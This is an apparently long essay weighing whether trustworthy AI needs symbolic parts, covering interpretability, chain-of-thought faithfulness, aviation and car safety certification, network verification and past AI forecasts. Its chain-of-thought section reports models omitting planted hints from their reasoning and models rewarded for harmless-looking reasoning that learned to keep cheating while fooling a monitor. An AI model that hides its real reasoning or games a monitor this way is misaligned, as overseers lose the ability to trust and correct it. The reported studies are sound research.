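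Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin reports that three rules about age and number of past crimes predict new arrests equally well. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% of forms with two entries. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas a judge reading the three rules would see at once that they leave it out too.

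COMPAS also shows that an explanation can match a system's outputs and still misstate how it produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses only those two factors could produce much the same scores.

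Three rules supply a trace, a reason and a general account, which is a strong case for readable rules when the data already consist of a few meaningful facts. Rudin says that simple models usually lose little or no accuracy on such data. What to do with other kinds of data is less clear. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complicated for such models, and cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* adds that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin's argument is also not for symbols as such, since a later paper by Rudin and others, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), counts specially designed neural networks as interpretable.

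### LeCun's case for testing

Yann LeCun told *Communications of the ACM* that explainability is a "non-issue". At a discussion held by the medical software company Nabla and summarised in its *AI in Healthcare* (2023), he pointed out that passengers trust taxi drivers whose decisions nobody can fully explain, and that doctors use treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. He called explanations "mostly rationalizations" and said that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is".

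David Bau gives two replies in the essay *In Code We Trust?* (2017). The first is that a system responding to 1,000 bits of input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. The second is that the world keeps changing after the test. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a random sample of a few thousand cases gives a good estimate of the average error rate however many cases exist. But the average doesn't show which cases produce errors, and the estimate is reliable only while new cases resemble the sampled ones.

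Rich Caruana, who took part with LeCun in a 2017 NIPS debate on interpretability, has described a flaw that ordinary testing would have missed. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that relied on it to send such patients home would have endangered them. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules. A clinical trial, the test LeCun prefers, might also have exposed it, but could have harmed patients.

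So LeCun is right about systems that people have tested thoroughly under the conditions they will be used in. Marra and colleagues likewise say that explanations may be optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model. To trust a system in unfamiliar cases, people need a faithful general account of it as well as good test scores, so that they can judge whether the tests cover those cases. A prisoner who wants to contest a refusal of parole needs a faithful explanation of that one decision, and an engineer looking for a fault needs a trace.

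### What a concept bottleneck reveals

A concept bottleneck is a way to get a trace from a system that takes in raw images. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

A neural network g turns the image x into a list ĉ of human-chosen concepts, such as "bone spurs present". The second stage, f, predicts the answer ŷ from those concepts alone. Suppose f scores the severity of arthritis as 1 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint). If the network reports bone spurs but no narrowing, the score is 3. A doctor who sees no spurs on the X-ray can change that entry to 0, which lowers the score to 1. In tests by Koh and colleagues, such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

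A layer of logical rules works much the same way. When DeepProbLog adds two handwritten digits, the digits its network recognises are the bottleneck, and a user can see that an answer of 9 came from a 4 and a 5. A rule used only as a penalty in training leaves no such record. As Marra and colleagues put it, explanations drawn from such a record are "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation" but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. The doctor can see that the score is 3 because the network reported bone spurs, but the trace would be the same whether the network reacted to the spurs or to a mark left by the scanner at a hospital that treats severe cases.

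Even the second stage can be misleading. Networks usually pass on a probability rather than a plain yes or no. To a doctor, 0.8 and 0.9 both mean "probably bone spurs", but if the two stages train together, they may settle on 0.9 for severe cases and 0.8 for mild ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this sort of leakage for a single concept as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

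where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another, Ĉ is the network's value for the concept, C is the true value and Y is the correct answer. If the network's value for "bone spurs" reveals more about severity than the presence of spurs does, it is carrying something else as well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that leakage undermines both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. A doctor who replaces 0.8 with 1 may unknowingly change "mild" to "severe".

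One remedy is to train the stages separately, and another is to pass on only 0 or 1. The second leaves much less room for a hidden code, but it discards the network's uncertainty. Neither ensures that the concepts have the right meaning, as shown by the car that classified pedestrians as red lights.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This finding relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network. Rudin distrusts such maps, and gives an example where the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looks nearly the same in a picture of a dog. The maps therefore give reason to suspect that the learned concepts are not meaningful, but they do not prove it.

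### Proofs that nobody can read

With hybrids that search for proofs, people can likewise check the finished proof but can't see why the system made the choices behind it. Chiatti and colleagues observe that people can give AlphaProof new lemmas, or give AlphaGo new rules for its game. But AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma, and AlphaGo can't explain why a move is promising, because a neural network makes those choices.

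The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. It is a complete and fully checked trace, but reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and the reader would still have to work out which lines contained the important ideas. Levent Alpöge's description of the strategy partly explains the proof, but it is written in ordinary prose, which Lean did not check.

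None of this makes the theorem less certain. People can rely on it without understanding the proof, much as LeCun says they rely on a well-tested drug, and a proof is a stronger guarantee than testing. But the proof doesn't provide, in a usable form, the ideas a mathematician needs to apply the method to another problem, or the general account of the system a company needs to predict which problems the system will solve next.

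### Reasoning written out in words

A chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes out, is an alternative that anyone can read. It looks like both a trace and a reason, and many researchers treat it as both. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on them as an account of what the model was really doing, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

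*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes what would justify treating a system's written steps as an explanation of its answer. Information from the question should reach the answer through those steps. If it also reaches the answer directly, the steps may sound plausible but have had little to do with the answer.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint evidently caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training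 rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve models with downloadable weights and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge it more often. Young scored the same cases in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

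| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes it is C" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag gives C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects C" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone broke into the answer key, and it is C" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

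The professor example shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then argue as if it had reached C independently. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard and possible updates to the model. A single percentage therefore can't measure how faithful written reasoning is. But under either method, a substantial share of the reasoning chains left out the factor that had changed the answer.

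Users who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### When the written steps matter

Arcuschin and others found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation. In another of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the answer came from something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near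 60". When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach.

The opposing view is that on hard problems the model needs the written steps, so they are part of the computation and not just a description of it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual steps in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and recorded the proportion of runs that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that proportion. Hard competition problems almost always had at least one important step, while easier ones had fewer, which supports the opposing view.

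But the wording did not reliably show which steps were important. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this changed nothing. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly. Du and colleagues studied small models, with at most 8 billion weights, so the pattern may differ in leading models.

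Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete, because a monitor that looks for signs of cheating needs only some of the relevant information to appear in the text. But Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor, and the model learned to write harmless text while still cheating.

Symbols can close part of the gap. Young describes a method by Lyu and others that uses the tool loop to do this. A program runs the written steps, so the answer is certain to follow from them, which is never certain when the steps are in prose. But the code doesn't show why the model wrote it. If the model subtracts five small kiwis, for example, the trace will show the subtraction but not the reason for it.

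### Predicting what a system will do next

A general account should predict how a system behaves when the input changes, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use this as their test. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it got the range wrong in 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the inputs' names instead of the arithmetic.

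The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a network's activations did not improve the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks. The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The study excluded methods that alter activations, such as the patching that revealed binding tags, so it doesn't show that looking inside networks is useless.

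Changing the input and watching the result worked much better, and cost one or two dollars per investigation. This is testing, as LeCun recommends, but the aim is to find causes rather than to measure a success rate. Hybrids need such experiments too. In the arthritis example, the formula shows how the score changes if "bone spurs" goes from 1 to 0, but someone has to try a different scanner to find out whether it would change the value of "bone spurs".

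## What safety certification demands

One version of the case for symbols holds that regulated industries such as aviation will accept only systems with symbolic parts. An authority has to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, so its maker can't release the software first and correct mistakes as users report them. Certifiers want a justification for every part of a system, and although an engineer can justify an explicit rule, nobody can justify an individual weight in a network.

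Marra and colleagues defend a moderate form of the argument. They expect symbolic layers that enforce rules on a network's outputs to help with certification too. Where full certification is too hard, they suggest certifying individual components or giving guarantees only within stated operating conditions. Chiatti and colleagues say that symbolic approaches to assurance "will remain essential". They base this on a theoretical result about interference and false recall in neural memory, which is only loosely related to how an authority approves a braking system. They also admit that the lack of formal neurosymbolic methods has not stopped industry from deploying products.

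### From requirement to code

Aviation authorities in America and Europe accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. Engineers first assign the software a level based on the harm that a failure could do. The failure rates below come from the rules for large aeroplanes and apply to the whole system, not to the software alone.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
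|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every condition, shown to change the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set amount of code |

Suppose an aircraft's spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after landing, may rise only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed them. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which code implements which requirement. They must show that every requirement has code that implements it and that all the code traces back to a requirement. The second check matters for safety because it exposes functions that nobody asked for.

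The engineers then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For "on the ground and armed", level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If no test reaches a piece of code, that indicates a missing requirement, a missing test or code that shouldn't be there.

DO-178C does not ask anyone to measure how often the software fails. Authorities accept disciplined development as grounds for confidence instead.

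ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, works similarly. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. The highest grade calls for the most thorough development and testing.

### Where networks don't fit

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its slides for a meeting with the American regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe how neural networks differ from ordinary software. People design ordinary software for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. A network's detailed design is produced by a training procedure and does not trace directly to anything the aircraft needs.

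Coverage has a different problem, because networks pass too easily. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. If it does the last step without a branch, a single test exercises every statement, and a network with random weights would get the same perfect score as a trained one. Counting branches is informative in ordinary code because the cases a programmer has thought of appear as branches, but in a network those cases are encoded in the weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

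The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded in its 2024 guidance with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model performs well enough on unseen data and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use.

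None of this requires explicit logic inside the system. But EASA will at first exclude networks trained on labelled data from levels A and B, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It says that operating experience is limited and that there are not yet ways to meet the hardest objectives. This is the best evidence for the advocates, because conventional software can reach level A and neural networks currently can't. EASA also reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

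The SAE and EUROCAE draft has much the same limits. It covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and stay fixed in service, and it stops at level C. According to the committee's slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is very different from tracing each line. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A companion paper on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

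In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its guidance for comment, adding symbolic AI to the techniques that need special treatment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, explains that engineers can trace every rule in a conventional program, but a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. Developers would therefore have to provide separate assurance for the knowledge and the reasoning. A system like Cyc would face some of the same questions as a neural network.

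### Cars and the AI Act

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. A neural network that processes camera images and misses a cyclist in low sun may not be malfunctioning, because it is computing what its weights specify. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a working system isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component in use. The argument can include explicit rules but doesn't have to. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

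The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A developer can meet all of them with a neural network. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed both dates in July 2026, partly because the harmonised technical standards were late. Only one of these, on quality management, had come out by October.

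The AI Act applies to aircraft and cars mostly through other laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in the part of its annex that includes aircraft and cars. EASA's proposal of November 2025 would carry the high-risk requirements into aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that hybrid and knowledge-based systems will come later, so the European rules for AI in aviation are reaching neurosymbolic systems after neural networks.

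### Three billion hours

If these rules ask for evidence instead of logic, the obvious evidence is a long record without failures. At level A, no such record is possible before approval. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, independently of each other. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a T so long that a system failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

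e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

This applies to any system, with or without symbols. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the same point about conventional flight software in the early 1990s. Authorities still approve that software because readable code and traceable requirements give them another reason for confidence. A neural network at level A would need a different reason for confidence.

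### A monitor that takes over

In one common design, a learned controller flies the aircraft while a simple program monitors the flight. If the aircraft approaches a safety limit, such as a minimum height above the ground, the program switches control to a conventional backup. Engineers can certify the monitoring program and the backup by the usual methods.

The arithmetic is attractive. If the controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such event in 100,000, the combined rate is

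10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Showing that the controller meets its share of the safety target takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous event. Showing the same for the monitor by testing would take about 300,000 successful interventions, which is feasible in simulation, and a proof could replace many of them. But if fog blinds both systems' sensors in one dangerous event out of a thousand, the combined failure rate can't fall below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ limit.

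This method does need a symbolic component, a monitor that checks the network's actions from outside, like the shields that protect learning agents. The monitor can be very simple. A rule that compares height with terrain needs no common-sense knowledge, and a general inference engine would make the monitor harder to certify.

EASA's guidance allows no reduction in assurance level for parts inside an AI component, so a monitor would presumably have to be outside the component to justify a lower level. EASA (2026) accepts similar reasoning more readily for software tools used on the ground. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. Mathematicians rely on the same principle when they use Lean to check a proof that a language model has found.

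### Proving things about a network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a trained network meets a requirement for every possible input. Consider a tiny network with one input and two hidden nodes:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1. Testing cannot cover every value of x, but three cases do, and the network is a linear formula within each. If x is below 0, y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, y equals x. If x is above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

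ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is the standard example. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 networks, each with 300 hidden nodes, that together took up less than three megabytes. Each node has two states, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, a solver that splits cases only where it has to and rules out large groups of them at once. One requirement was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for every network to which the requirement applied. It also found inputs that violated some other requirements.

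The solver and the requirement are both symbolic, but the aircraft carries only the network. This counts against the claim that a trustworthy system must contain a separate symbolic component, though not against the claim that people need symbols to establish trust.

The method has two serious limits. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny compared with a language model. Their inputs are also distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" has an exact meaning. Nobody can write a comparable formula to define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. For camera networks, researchers mostly prove narrower properties, for example that a small change in brightness won't change the answer.

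### Limits on use, and large fleets

Developers can also restrict where a system operates. EASA asks for evidence that the system works within a declared domain, such as daylight landings at listed airports. According to the blog post on the new proposal, EASA treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can say that an output arose in conditions the system was meant to handle, even though they can't say which requirement produced it.

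A restriction makes representative testing much easier and reduces exposure. If the network is active for only 1% of flight time, it may fail once in 10 million hours of use and still meet a limit of one failure per billion flight hours. Testing would still take 30 million hours. The boundary has to be explicit, but it needn't be a symbolic component, since a pilot with a checklist can enforce "daylight only". Software with a clock could also enforce that rule, but to enforce "no fog" it may need another network to recognise the fog.

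For cars, evidence from large fleets can be enough, because the standard of comparison is much lower. This evidence requires no symbols. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about two years.

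However, the public bears the risk while this evidence accumulates. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the previous version drove the miles. A developer can replay old journeys in simulation to see what has changed, but then has to show that the simulation is realistic.

### Mobileye's rules and Waymo's record

Self-driving cars offer the nearest thing to a test of the argument. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published an explicit set of safety rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

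d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can promise, and B is the hardest the front car could brake. At 20 metres per second for both cars, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

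If a car keeps this distance and brakes as specified, it can't run into the car in front, whatever its route-planning network does. That is a guarantee about decisions, but it assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and judged its speed correctly. For perception, Mobileye relies on redundancy instead of logic. One set of networks uses cameras and another uses radar and lidar. If each misses something important once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. That independence is doubtful, since heavy rain affects both.

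Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies much more on learned models and has far more evidence from the road. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than two over that distance.

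Waymo's record shows that a largely learned system can be much safer than human drivers without anyone tracing its decisions to requirements. But Waymo says a separate onboard layer checks the routes its learned model proposes, so the record doesn't show that symbols are unnecessary. Outsiders can't tell how many crashes that layer prevents. Mobileye has no comparable public record of driverless miles, so no one can say whether its rules would do better.

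Crash rates can also miss faults that checking against a rule would reveal. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had passed school buses stopped for children at least 19 times. Waymo knew of no injuries, so the violations did not appear in the injury figures. The company issued a software recall in December. The rule "Never pass a stopped school bus with its sign out" is explicit. A symbolic check would have helped if the cars detected the sign and drove on, but not if they failed to recognise it.

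No American regulator had required such a check in advance. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate and demand a recall afterwards, though states such as California also require permits. So at least one regulated industry has put learned systems into service based on their results.

### Medical devices

Medicine has gone further in this direction. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them. In its trial, which had results from 819 patients, it detected about 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. By mid-2025, the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries. Developers must still document and test their software, but they justify its diagnoses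 by clinical performance rather than by rules that a doctor can read.

The agency can work this way because it accepts error rates that a trial can measure. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate a miss rate of 13%, and a missed patient may be caught at the next screening. Aircraft failures can't be caught by a later check, and no trial can measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

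### What the rules require

| Standard or law | State in December 2026 | Does it require explicit logic? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | In effect, yes: readable code that traces to requirements |
| ISO 26262 | In use | In effect, yes, for conventional software |
| EASA guidance on AI | Second issue available, third in preparation | No, but networks can't yet reach levels A and B |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | No, but it stops at level C |
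| ISO/PAS 8800 | In use | No: a safety argument backed by evidence |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| American approval of medical devices | In use | No: clinical and technical evidence |

The standards that effectively require explicit logic were written for conventional software, so they do not prove that safety needs it. The engineers who wrote them assumed that people would write the code, and chose checks to suit. Such checks may mean little for a neural network, as the coverage measure shows. Newer rules still require hazard analysis, and stronger evidence where more harm is possible, but they replace line-by-line tracing with evidence about data and performance.

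Still, tracing is a way to look for behaviour that nobody asked for and that performance figures can miss because it may never appear in a test. Testing will probably find such behaviour in time if one failure in a thousand hours is tolerable, but not if the limit is one in a billion. The available substitutes are then a verified monitor or a mathematical proof. Both use symbols, so the argument from certification is sound for the most dangerous functions, at least for now. But it supports a small monitor beside the network or a solver that produces proofs in the laboratory, not the store of knowledge and the reasoning engine that Marcus wants at the centre of the system.

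## How predictions made since 2019 have fared

Since 2019, Marcus has made many forecasts about what language models would fail to do, and more optimistic people have made forecasts too. These forecasts concern four things: capability (whether a system can do a task at all), reliability (whether it does the task every time), method (whether symbols or scaling will bring progress) and business. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. A forecast that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right, so at best it has held so far.

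### The questions GPT-2 got wrong

Marcus's questions about the dry cleaner's and the frogs came from an unfinished benchmark that he presented in December 2019. A third group of tests in his 2020 paper tested GPT-2 on what happens when someone breaks a glass bottle. GPT-2 wrote that water in the bottle "will probably roll" and that toy soldiers in it would "probably follow you in there".

Leading models now have little trouble with questions like these, as their single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest. Correct answers to the original questions would prove little today, because those questions have been in print for years and later models may have trained on them. Tests with newly written texts, such as those about objects in boxes, are better evidence. They also show large improvements, though models still make some strange errors.

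Marcus's prediction that AI would "forever resemble GPT-2" applied only to systems that do not reason over structured models of the world. If today's language models have no such models, the prediction was wrong about capability. If they have learned some, as the Othello network did, the prediction never applied to them. In either case, GPT-2's blunders were not a permanent feature of networks trained on text. His prediction that people would be unable to rely on such systems when circumstances differed from the training data has proved much more accurate.

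### A wall, a calculator and a bubble

Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong about capability. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of work by the evaluation group METR, GPT-2 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person two seconds. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could complete half of those that take a person nearly two hours. Marcus could answer that developers have since changed the method the essay criticized, so nobody knows how capable models built the old way would have become.

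Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, made a narrower claim about MathGLM, a network trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, and did worse on longer numbers. Since a pocket calculator gets them all right, Marcus concluded that the network had never learned what multiplication is and that language models "on their own remain stuck".

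These scores don't settle whether the network had learned the method. Suppose long multiplication of two five-digit numbers takes 50 small steps. A system that follows the method and gets 99.7% of the steps right would get about 86% of the answers right. Ten-digit numbers take roughly four times as many steps, so its score would fall to about 55%. Accuracy should therefore fall with length both for a system that follows the method but makes occasional mistakes and for one that only imitates it. Models can now call a calculator or Python, which supports Marcus's advice to build hybrids but leaves open what the network can learn by itself.

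The forecast of July 2024 was much bolder. Marcus wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out" and expected the bubble to begin to burst within 12 months. His reasons included a technical plateau, the lack of a killer app, and persistent hallucinations and "boneheaded errors". July 2025 passed without a collapse, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market launch a blockbuster. A crash could still come, but it would be too late to make the forecast correct.

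Marcus correctly predicted that the errors would persist, but he misjudged how customers would respond. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person usually reviews the output before it takes effect. An unreliable product can sell well if checking its work takes less effort than doing the work.

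### Hallucinations by 2025

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and Marcus offered to bet $25,000. Crovitz adds that, according to Marcus, Suleyman then said a model that was still wrong 20% of the time would count as a success.

Suleyman's forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense of its words. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes high-profile fabrications that were still embarrassing users in June 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released late that year, still guessed far more often than it declined to answer when it lacked the answer. Under the 20% definition, the forecast can't be scored without an agreed set of questions, because any model will meet the definition on easy questions and fail it on obscure ones.

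Crovitz, who runs a company that rates news sources, expected that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. In April of that year, a former Google researcher said the problem would be solvable within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). Both were too optimistic. The experts in O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’* (2023) doubted that the problem would ever go away, and they have not been proved wrong yet.

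The usability expert Jakob Nielsen came closer to claiming that scaling brings reliability. His *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (2025) argued that larger models hallucinate less and that waiting for better models was a good strategy. Some later models did guess far less, but guessing rates don't follow model size.

### The bets

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk to back his optimism about AI with money. A later bet did find a taker. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000. The tasks are:

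- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
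- translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

A panel of judges will decide, and may allow some tailoring of a system to each task, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Brundage's position looks stronger than it did. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and AI has translated very long proofs into Lean, though the bet requires success on all 20 papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less clearly a success, because the bet requires discoveries "with little or no human involvement" and Levent Alpöge guided the work. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all of the other eight tasks. Several of those require reliability, and a single invented legal case could be enough to fail one of them. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet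 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The outcome will provide little evidence about whether trustworthy AI needs symbols, because any system may use tools. Another of Marcus's forecasts is better suited to that question because it is about a specific kind of system. According to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions*, he expects that "pure" language models will still hallucinate and make stupid errors in 2029, though other architectures may do better. Testing this forecast will require finding a pure language model.

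### The record so far

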